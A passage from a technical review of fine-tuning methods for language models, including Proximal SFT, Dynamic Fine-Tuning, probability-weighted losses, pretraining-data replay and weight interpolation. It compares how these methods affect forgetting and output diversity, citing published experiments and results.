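$$\min\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}},\; 1+\epsilon\right)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the demonstrated token's probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, the token contributes no gradient until the next refresh of the copy. In the main experiments $\epsilon$ is 0.28, and the copy changes after every batch of 256 examples, which the program processes in eight groups of 32.

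The limit resets at each refresh, so even if it held exactly, a token's probability could still rise from 1% to 50% in 16 refreshes. A token that starts above 78% can reach 100% without meeting the limit. The clip therefore mainly slows the learning of unlikely tokens and does little to limit increases for tokens that are already likely.

The clip probably also acts on only some of the unlikely tokens. If the program uses each example once per refresh, as the settings suggest, the clip can affect a token only after other examples have raised its probability. This would fit the team's observation that the clip most often affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which recur across reasoning demonstrations.

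Entropy nevertheless stayed much steadier over ten epochs of Proximal SFT than in ordinary SFT. The clip can't be the reason, because entropy was even higher without it, though training became unstable. Smaller updates are a more likely cause. Proximal SFT used a learning rate of 0.000001, one-twentieth of the rate for ordinary SFT, and made eight times as many updates. Cutting ordinary SFT's learning rate to a quarter of its original value raised its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 54.4% to 68.9%, close to Proximal SFT's 73.0%. Its 2024 AIME score fell by less than a point.

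In Wang and colleagues' own setup, entropy was almost the same with Proximal SFT (0.32 nats) as with ordinary SFT (0.31 nats). A stricter version, which never refreshes the copy, keeps the model near its starting point, but it learns little. The model scored 13.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 11.3% before training and 19.4% when the copy was refreshed.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the change to the weights. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

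$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it also seems likely to help preserve the base model's behavior, since it cannot make most possible changes to the weights.

However, LoRA limits the rank of the change, not its size. The entries of $B$ and $A$ can keep growing, and the logits with them, so the model can still become overconfident. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured a drop in variety after cross-entropy training with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model compressed to 4 bits per weight. LoRA did not prevent this loss of diversity, but it may have reduced it, since they did not train the same models without adapters for comparison.

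### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, propose nearly the opposite of focal loss. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which it treats as a constant:

$$-\text{constant}(p_i)\,\log p_i$$

The argument treats SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. The cross-entropy gradient is the same as if the model sampled its own answers and earned a reward only when it produced the demonstrated one. That reward is 1 divided by the answer's probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 would earn 1,000. Wu and colleagues think that these large rewards for unlikely answers make SFT unstable and prone to memorisation. Multiplying by the answer's probability makes every such reward equal to 1.

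The change to each logit becomes

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\, p_i\,(y_j - p_j)$$

DFT scales the usual cross-entropy update by the probability the model gives the demonstrated token, so it makes 99% of the update at a probability of 0.99 and 1% at 0.01. With only two possible tokens and a learning rate of 1, raising the demonstrated token's probability from 1% to 50% takes 3 steps with cross-entropy and about 56 with DFT. Raising it from 90% to 99% takes about 45 steps with either. DFT therefore reinforces tokens that are already likely almost as fast as cross-entropy does, but learns unlikely ones much more slowly.

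DFT also narrows outputs when the demonstrations themselves vary. Suppose 60% of them continue "I like" with "coffee" and 40% with "tea", and the model considers only these two words. The average change to the logit for "coffee" is

$$\eta\,(0.6-0.4)\,p_{\text{coffee}}\,(1-p_{\text{coffee}})$$

This is positive at every probability between 0 and 1, so training continues until the probability of "tea" reaches zero. Training with cross-entropy would have stopped at 60/40. The model that has lost "tea" also scores higher on a single-answer test, because it matches a randomly chosen demonstration 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the model that preserves the split.

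The accuracy gains can be large. After training on 100,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five benchmarks with DFT and 18.0% with ordinary SFT. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which favours a sharper model, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap. On factual questions, where the model had to learn things it didn't know, DFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary SFT raised it to 36.6%.

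Evidence that DFT sharpens real models is limited but consistent with the effect expected from its gradient. Chen, Liu and Meng measured the overlap between a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to AIME problems and found a Self-BLEU of 51.3 after DFT, compared with 43.1 after cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues found slightly lower entropy after DFT, 0.29 nats compared with 0.31. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where rewarding likely tokens tends to lower entropy and rewarding unlikely ones tends to raise it.

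Wu and colleagues found that DFT increased both the number of training-data tokens with very high probabilities and the number with very low ones. The low-probability tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so DFT seems to leave some choices of wording unlearned while making the model more confident in others.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

Many of these losses differ from cross-entropy only in how much weight they give a token at each probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study the family

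$$\frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ approaches zero and has DFT's gradient at $\alpha = 1$. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^\alpha$. The table compares this multiplier with those of other losses. GEM's depends on the whole distribution, so its row assumes a single alternative token.

| Loss | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
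|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GEM, $\beta=0.7$ | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| SED-SFT, where it applies | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| DFT ($\alpha=1$) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| $\alpha=10$ | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

GEM, SED-SFT and focal loss preserve diversity by weakening updates on tokens that are already likely. DFT and its relatives weaken updates on unlikely tokens, for a different purpose. Li, Qiu and colleagues group GEM with DFT as a loss that relies on the model's existing predictions, but the table suggests that GEM belongs with focal loss.

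Their experiments indicate that ignoring low-probability tokens is enough to produce DFT's accuracy gains. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average maths accuracy was 22.7% with cross-entropy, 36.5% with $\alpha = 1$, and 38.2% with cross-entropy that skipped demonstrated tokens with a probability below 0.2. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar rule, which keeps the ordinary gradient for tokens above a probability threshold and limits it for tokens below.

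Such thresholds can also remove diversity. If a model gives "coffee" a probability of 90% and "tea" 10%, a threshold of 0.2 discards every demonstration of "tea", and training pushes "coffee" towards 100% even if the demonstrations are evenly split.

Whether ignoring low-probability tokens improves accuracy depends on how much probability the model already assigns to the demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in the maths demonstrations an average probability of 0.81. For medical reasoning, where models averaged about 0.5, Li, Qiu and colleagues found little difference between cross-entropy and $\alpha = 1$. For puzzles built from text art, where the average was about 0.01, cross-entropy was clearly better.

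A loss could give less weight both to tokens the model finds surprising and to tokens it already predicts confidently. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested a loss that does roughly this, called λ-PR. It produced by far the most varied stories, but for Mistral 12B their quality fell to 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8 after cross-entropy and 3.9 for the base model. The model apparently learned too little from the demonstrations because neither kind of token had much influence on training.

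The label's probability alone also doesn't explain why it is low. A label with a probability of 0.1 might be one of ten good ways to start a sentence, or the correct date where the model gives a wrong one a probability of 0.9. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) therefore combines the label's probability with the position's entropy. It gives less weight to easily replaceable tokens at uncertain positions and more to confident mistakes. This should also help preserve variety, since training would update the model less where several continuations are acceptable.

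Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a broader account that covers KL penalties as well. For any loss, they subtract its gradient on the logits from the model's current probabilities. The result is the target distribution towards which the loss is pushing at that moment. If a loss gives a token a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the target is

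$$w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

Lowering the loss weight keeps the model closer to its current distribution but never restores alternatives that training has already suppressed. A KL penalty can restore them, because the part of the target not set by the training data comes from the base model.

Xie and colleagues' loss, Target-SFT, keeps DFT's weight on the label and fills the rest of the target with a blend of predictions from the current model and a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It had the highest average accuracy in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested. DFT's weighting alone was less reliable. On medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 38.6%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary SFT. These scores are average accuracies over 16 samples, so they don't measure how much the answers vary. Using an instruction-tuned teacher may also reproduce its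 lack of diversity in the trained model.

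## Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning

A KL penalty usually compares the fine-tuned model with the base model only on the demonstrations, where the fine-tuning loss pulls hardest in the other direction. Replay instead adds ordinary text to the training data. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples is pretraining text, the objective is

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \rho\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where both terms are cross-entropy losses. Relative to the SFT loss, the text loss has a weight of $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is about 0.01 for 1% replay and 1 for an even split.

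OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT (2022), an early instruction-following model, to limit the loss of performance on standard benchmarks.

### How replay holds predictions in place

Cross-entropy pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so replay has no effect on average while the two match. Suppose ordinary text continues "I like" with "tea" 40% of the time, and the base model has learned this. If SFT lowers the probability to 10%, each replay step raises the logit for "tea" by $0.3\,\eta\rho$ on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Replay can therefore restore alternatives that SFT has made less likely, whereas GEM and focal loss only slow their decline.

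Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, analyse a version that matches the initial model's predictions on saved text. For a small change in the logits at one position, the penalty is half the variance of that change under the model's probabilities. Raising the logit of a token with probability $f_j$ by $\epsilon$ therefore costs about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} f_j (1-f_j)\,\epsilon^2$$

For a good alternative with probability 0.3, this is $0.105\,\epsilon^2$. For a nonsense token with probability one in ten million, it is about two million times smaller. Replay therefore protects plausible alternatives much more strongly than the tail, the reverse of an entropy bonus.

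But the penalty covers only the contexts in the replayed text. A weight change that doesn't affect the model's predictions in those contexts does not increase the penalty, even if it alters every answer the model gives in a chat.

### How much text is enough

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how the replay fraction affects forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal opinions and computer code. Across 1,500 runs, the fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the replay fractions were 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The team evaluated each run at the point where its loss on held-out target text was lowest, and defined forgetting as the increase in loss on pretraining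 text.

They conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no effect on the target loss. In one run, this required only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. When they limited the pretraining text so that long runs repeated it many times, the model began to overfit to the replayed text as well.

The increase in pretraining loss follows the formula

$$A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+B\rho)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

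where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. Bethune and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of capacity. Replay reserves a fraction $\rho$ of the parameters for the old text, and these parameters are $B$ times as effective there because they already suit it.

The fitted constants allow a closer look at the 1% rule. The table shows how much of the first term each replay fraction removes.

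| Fine-tuning text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| arXiv papers | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| GitHub code | 43% | 82% | 93% |
| Maths exercises | 82% | 96% | 99% |

By this calculation, 1% replay removes between half and nearly all of the avoidable forgetting, and it works best for text least like the pretraining data. Replay cannot remove the constant $E$, which is about 0.05 nats. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the improvement made there.

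The effect of replay also depends on model size. For fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, the formula predicts that the smallest model's loss rises by about 0.68 nats without replay and 0.22 with 1% replay. For the largest model, the predicted increases are about 0.11 and 0.07 nats.

These runs continued training on plain documents, without prompts or a chat template. They show that a small amount of text is enough to preserve predictions on similar text, but they don't test question answering.

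### Replay can improve the new task

In Bethune and colleagues' runs, a little replay sometimes lowered the loss on the target text as well. Kotha and Liang (2026) studied this effect in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, using much larger replay fractions, from 25% to 87.5%. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. The general text was C4, a filtered web corpus, and the target domains were maths (FineMath), code (StarCoder) and instruction following (Flan).

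They report gains as data efficiency, where a value of 2 means that training without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same held-out loss. They tested replay in ordinary fine-tuning and in mid-training, where the target data arrives at the end of pretraining as part of the same learning-rate schedule. The last column shows the best result when some target data could also appear earlier in pretraining.

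| Target | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training with some target data earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Replay helped most when the target data was new to the model. Once three-quarters of that data had appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and could do harm.

Kotha and Liang suggest two explanations for why replay helps. The loss jumps during the first steps of fine-tuning, and replay may reduce this jump or give the model more steps to recover. Replay may also reduce overfitting to a small, noisy dataset. They illustrate the second explanation with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. When there are fewer target points than dimensions, fitting the target data alone can do worse than guessing, and mixing in pretraining points removes much of the error.

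In that toy problem, penalising large weights worked even better than replay. But weight decay, the corresponding technique for language models, hardly helped, possibly because it treats all weights alike, whereas replay discourages only the changes that affect predictions on real text.

Reducing overfitting may matter more for diversity than reducing forgetting. Skobelev and colleagues' bound implies that a model close enough to the distribution of human answers in forward KL divergence cannot have collapsed. Replay lowered the held-out loss on Flan, so it moved the model closer to the distribution of Flan's answers. This argument is indirect, and many Flan tasks have one short correct answer, but it is a reason to expect some diversity benefit on the instructions themselves.

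Kotha and Liang also tested replay on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on web browsing demonstrations, replaying general instruction data improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%. They also trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying web text improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. The browsing test is closer to ordinary SFT, but its replayed data were chat answers, not pretraining text.

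Putting fine-tuning data into pretraining also helps at a larger scale. Models with 1 billion parameters were each fine-tuned on a 300-million-token dataset of chemistry, mathematical proofs or symbolic music. Their held-out loss was 0.8% to 2.0% lower when the dataset had also been a small part of their pretraining mix. On the music data, 10% replay during fine-tuning helped models pretrained without the music data, but they still performed much worse than models pretrained with it.

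Including domain data in pretraining probably helps, again, by reducing overfitting, because general text surrounds the domain examples in every batch. One model was trained on the music data about 33 times during pretraining and still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before. With only 3 million tokens of domain data, however, long pretraining repeated the examples so often that including them could do harm. Developers who start from someone else's pretrained model also cannot use this method.

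### Replay without the original data

Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with text that the model generates before fine-tuning. The paper compares two replay losses: cross-entropy on the generated tokens, and the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, computed over the whole vocabulary at each position.

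The two losses have the same average gradient on text sampled from the original model, but the KL loss uses all the token probabilities, so its gradient is less noisy.

Marek and colleagues tested this on a 205-million-parameter model, which they pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of maths. KL replay caused the least forgetting and worked about as well with generated text as with real pretraining text. Cross-entropy replay was only slightly worse. Low-rank adapters learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. The replay loss had a weight of 10, about a thousand times its relative weight under 1% replay.

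Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on more Spanish. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Small models designed to be cheap to run often have very long pretraining runs, so replay may hinder them more in learning the new task.

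The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language. To generate replay text, they gave the model only the beginning-of-sequence token, without a chat template. The model produced passages that resembled pretraining documents, such as the abstract of a medical trial. KL replay on this text almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. It worked equally well on text from the Olmo 3 training data, which stood in for Llama's unpublished data. Cross-entropy replay on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model was learning a second new distribution.

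Riemer, Miehling and colleagues report the opposite for stand-in text in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen instruction models with low-rank adapters and found that cross-entropy replay of an open web corpus was very effective against forgetting. Their full method adds a KL penalty. The two experiments use different models, text and fine-tuning methods, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. KL replay seems the safer choice when the original data are unavailable.

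Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found that samples generated without a prompt reduced forgetting more than a portion of the real pretraining data did. They tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo base model and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) is more critical of training on a model's own outputs. It defines any resulting change in the model's predictions as forgetting, which makes some degradation inevitable. This concern is strongest when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's outputs. When a frozen copy of the original model generates the replay data, the average replay gradient is zero at the start, so sampling adds noise but no systematic drift.

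However, the sampling settings affect diversity. In the earlier four-country example, the model gives Mexico a probability of 64%. If a developer generated the replay data at a temperature of 0.5, Mexico would make up 87% of the answers, and cross-entropy replay would teach the model this narrower distribution. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling at a temperature of 1.

### Forgetting and narrowing

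A model forgets when it gets worse at something it could do before, and narrows when its samples become more alike. If a model that used to name several Spanish-speaking countries now always says "Mexico", it has narrowed, but an accuracy test shows no forgetting because every answer is still correct. Conversely, a model that has lost its knowledge of geography might give a different wrong answer each time.

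Loss on pretraining text detects some narrowing that accuracy misses. If the base model's predictions match the distribution of the text, any increase in loss equals the forward KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones, which is large when common continuations become unlikely. But this measures narrowing only on text similar to the test text. Because a chat template reliably distinguishes conversations from other text, the model can keep varied predictions for web pages while giving nearly identical answers to questions, and still have a low loss on both the replayed text and the demonstrations.

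Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity in SFT to two causes: forgetting what the base model knew, and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Mixing in pretraining data directly addresses only the first. As evidence, they point out that GEM, which was designed to limit forgetting, and focal loss, which emphasises rare examples, each made answers more varied. But both losses also weaken updates on tokens the model already predicts confidently, so these results don't separate the two causes.

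### Replay in chat format

Shi and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether replay data has to match the format in which people use the model. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short factual questions and answers, using two subject areas in separate runs. The models learned the new facts but became much worse at other tasks. Their median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter entirely in lower case encouraging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital.

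The team then compared several ways of keeping each model close to its original behaviour. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and subject. Answer length is relative to the original model, and the last column is the average decline on five general benchmarks.

| What the model replays | IFEval change (points) | Answer length | Average decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 |
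| KL penalty on the new answers only | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 |
| Its own text, generated without a prompt | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| Instructions with a dataset's answers | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| Instructions with its own answers, cross-entropy | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Instructions with its own answers, KL | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 |

Replaying text generated without a prompt recovered about two-thirds of the drop in IFEval score, so replay outside the chat format affects chat behaviour. Replaying the same number of tokens in the form of chat answers recovered nearly all of it. The KL penalty on the new answers had little effect, although it covered only about a tenth as many positions as the other KL methods. The models learned a similar number of new facts in every case.

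The choice of benchmark probably explains why replay without a template looked sufficient in the Verilog experiment. In Shi and colleagues' runs without replay, accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.4 points when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, while scores on tasks that required a written answer fell by 28 to 45 points. The Verilog experiment measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, so it could have missed a similar drop on written answers.

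These results are for models that had already been instruction-tuned. Replaying such a model's answers can preserve the variety it still has but cannot restore what it lost when it was first fine-tuned. A developer starting from a base model has no good chat answers to replay. The developer could prompt the base model with worked examples, as Li and colleagues did to measure its diversity, and train on several of its answers to each prompt. That would amount to adding more varied demonstrations, many of which would be poor.

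*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining the two kinds of replay to fine-tune Nemotron 3 Super, an open model. The training mixture includes some of the model's original training data and its own answers to chat and instruction prompts. The aim was to preserve general abilities, not diversity specifically.

### Evidence on diversity

No study appears to have compared the variety of chat answers after SFT with and without replayed pretraining text. Bethune, Kotha, Marek and their co-authors report losses and accuracy, while Shi and colleagues mainly report benchmark scores and answer lengths. These measures don't show whether repeated samples differ. Answer length would also complicate a comparison, because replay that restores longer answers could raise a diversity score without making the ideas more varied.

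The closest measurement comes from reinforcement learning. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* replays worked solutions during training and compares groups of eight answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging the results over six benchmarks.

| Model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.480 | 0.080 |
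| After GRPO | 0.388 | 0.057 |
| After training with replay | 0.449 | 0.073 |

Replay preserved about two-thirds of the variety that GRPO alone removed, by both measures. The replayed examples were solutions to the same kind of problem as the test, so the result supports replaying data in the format whose variety one wants to protect. It gives little evidence about whether replaying web pages would keep chat answers varied.

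Karouzos and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 also suggest that chat-format data matter, because the Instruct model's SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost.

### Costs

When replay makes up a fraction $\rho$ of the training data, each pass over the demonstrations takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps. Replay at 1% therefore adds almost no steps, while 50% doubles them and 87.5% requires eight times as many. Marek and colleagues found that replay allows a higher learning rate without the usual forgetting, and hence fewer steps, which can offset part of this increase.

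KL replay also requires predictions from the original model. Riemer and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning then takes about 1.5 times as much computation for the same examples. Low-rank adapters remove the need for a second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the adapter recovers the original. Shi and colleagues' method doubled the number of sequences per step and replayed roughly ten times as many tokens as the new answers contained. Even so, training these small models on the biomedical questions took at most 2.2 GPU-hours each.

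Too much replay can also slow learning of the new task. When Shi and colleagues raised the weight of the replay loss from 0.25 to 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less, but its gain on the new facts shrank by a quarter. The effect of web-text replay on instruction following is harder to judge, because the lower loss on Flan is a good sign but doesn't show whether a newly fine-tuned base model keeps to a word limit or stops at the end of its answer.

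A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same demonstrations mixed with 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% web text, keeping the number of passes over the demonstrations fixed. The test would compare IFEval scores, pass@k and the number of distinct answers to open-ended prompts, with and without the chat template. If mixing in web text mainly protects predictions on ordinary text, the extra variety should appear mostly without the template.

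## Interpolating weights with the base model or an earlier checkpoint

Weight interpolation avoids the extra training steps of replay by mixing two finished sets of parameters. If $\theta_0$ holds the parameters of the earlier model and $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned one, the merged model is

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. Merging doesn't need a GPU, and the merged model takes the same amount of compute to run as either original model.

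Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced the method as WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally gave 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either model on both measures. Fine-tuning alone did no better than the averaged models at any learning rate or number of epochs they tried. They recommend the equal average ($\alpha = 0.5$) when nothing else is known about the task.

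With language models, the earlier model can be an early checkpoint from the same SFT run or the base model. Unlike the base model, an early checkpoint has already learned to answer questions in the right format, so interpolating with the base model can weaken that ability more.

### Why averaging two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a useless network. Two networks trained from separate random starting weights can do the same task with their internal units in a different order, so averaging combines unrelated units. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which such an average classified images no better than chance.

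Averaging weights can work when the networks share part of their training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) calls two networks linearly mode connected if the error hardly rises along the straight line between their weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image models settle into one connected region early in training. If language models behave similarly, checkpoints from the first and tenth epochs of one run should be safe to average.

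Connectivity explains why the average still works, but not why its answers would be more varied. An approximation helps with that. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the logits change roughly in proportion, so the merged model's logits are close to a weighted average of its parents' logits. Its probabilities are then

$$p \propto p_0^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_1^{\,\alpha}$$

Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging weights and averaging outputs are exactly equivalent when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.

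The table applies the formula to a model that, after SFT, assigns almost all the probability to "coffee" and no more to "tea" than to a fragment of computer code.

| | Base | After SFT | SFT at temperature 2 | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | 0.70 | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.993 |
| "tea" | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0065 |
| Code fragment | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0000012 |

A higher temperature raises the probabilities of "tea" and the code fragment equally, but averaging the weights with the base model's raises the probability of "tea" and lowers that of the fragment, because the base model still assigns "tea" a higher probability. In principle, averaging can therefore recover good alternatives that no temperature setting can.

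Many merging tools also offer spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ as the angle between the two weight vectors, it computes

$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_0 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1$$

Fine-tuning usually leaves only a small angle between the weight vectors of the two models, so it hardly matters whether they are combined by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) or ordinary linear interpolation. At an angle of 10 degrees, an equal SLERP average multiplies each model's weights by 0.502, compared with 0.5 for a linear average.

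### Averaging an early and a late SFT checkpoint

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on maths for ten epochs, then averaged the weights of each later checkpoint equally with those of the first-epoch checkpoint. Without averaging, pass@k fell as pass@1 improved, but with averaging both rose throughout training. The final averaged model also had higher pass@1 than the last SFT checkpoint and higher pass@k than the first-epoch checkpoint.

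The gain persisted when a reward model picked the best of several solutions as the single answer. On MATH-500, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final SFT checkpoint, and the gap widened as the number of samples grew.

Dang and colleagues also compared weight averaging with early stopping and higher sampling temperatures. Stopping SFT early kept pass@k high but lowered pass@1. Raising the temperature as far as 1.6 improved pass@k, but the ordinary model did not match the final averaged model at any point in training. A high temperature made error rates more even across problems but raised the mean error, whereas weight averaging lowered both the mean and the spread in their bound on pass@k. Min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, did not remove the drawback of a high temperature.

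This is stronger evidence than most of the new losses have, because the comparison includes both temperature and an early checkpoint. The main weakness is that training ran for ten epochs on 30,000 problems, which is likely to cause overfitting, so there was a lot to repair. In the milder OpenThoughts run, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Dang and colleagues averaged the final checkpoint with the one from epoch 3. This improved both pass@1 and pass@k on the 2024 AIME, but that test has only 30 problems. The team left larger models to future work.

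Averaging also has a drawback when SFT is meant to teach new facts. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) applied WiSE-FT to models that had to absorb specialist material and cite it. Keeping less of the fine-tuning improved recall of citations outside the training set but weakened what the model had learned. The paper's measure of absorbed knowledge ranged from 0.619 to 0.746 along the interpolation path, and no scaled-down version of ordinary SFT exceeded the full one. The paper concludes that WiSE-FT reaches "a different part of the frontier, not a better one". Averaging may work better for maths SFT because the base model can already do much of the maths.

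### Reinforcement learning from an averaged model

When Dang and colleagues trained models with GRPO, the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the final SFT checkpoint or the early checkpoint with the best pass@4. This held for Gemma on grade-school problems and Qwen on MATH. The final checkpoint improved slowly, and the early one improved faster but remained below the averaged model.

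They also analyse a simplified problem, with several equally good answers and one bad answer, to show why the starting point could matter so much. They prove that without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, end up giving a single good answer all the probability. One good answer happens to be sampled more often, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more likely. If REINFORCE converges with a KL penalty towards the starting model, the good answers keep their original proportions, so a 99/1 split between two of them stays 99/1. In this setting, reinforcement learning never restores the variety that SFT removed.

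*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested a similar repair on a more extreme case, the 4-billion-parameter EvoLM trained on maths demonstrations for up to 32 epochs.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | MATH-500 pass@1 | Gain from extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| 2 epochs | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| 32 epochs | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

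The last 30 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.6 points and removed most of the remaining entropy. Reinforcement learning then improved the overtrained model much less than the one trained for two epochs. The overtrained model's weights changed less even though its gradients were larger.

Their remedy starts by averaging the overtrained model with the base model, and they report that an equal average recovers most of the lost entropy. A second step targets the neurons that contribute most to the overconfidence:

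1. Run the base and overtrained models on sample answers and find the positions where their entropies differ most.
2. Estimate how much each neuron adds to the target token's logit at those positions.
3. Reset the neurons with the largest contributions to their base-model values.

The complete method made later reinforcement learning more effective, and on unfamiliar tasks it led to better performance than training from the two-epoch checkpoint. Dang and colleagues interpolated with an early checkpoint, but this method uses the base model, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on that choice. However, a developer who can stop fine-tuning after two epochs has less need for the method.

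### Averaging an instruct model with its base

Hu and colleagues average the weights of each released instruct model with those of its base model, so they don't need the training data or intermediate checkpoints. They use "instruction tuning" to mean all alignment-related post-training, including preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much of the lost diversity came from SFT.

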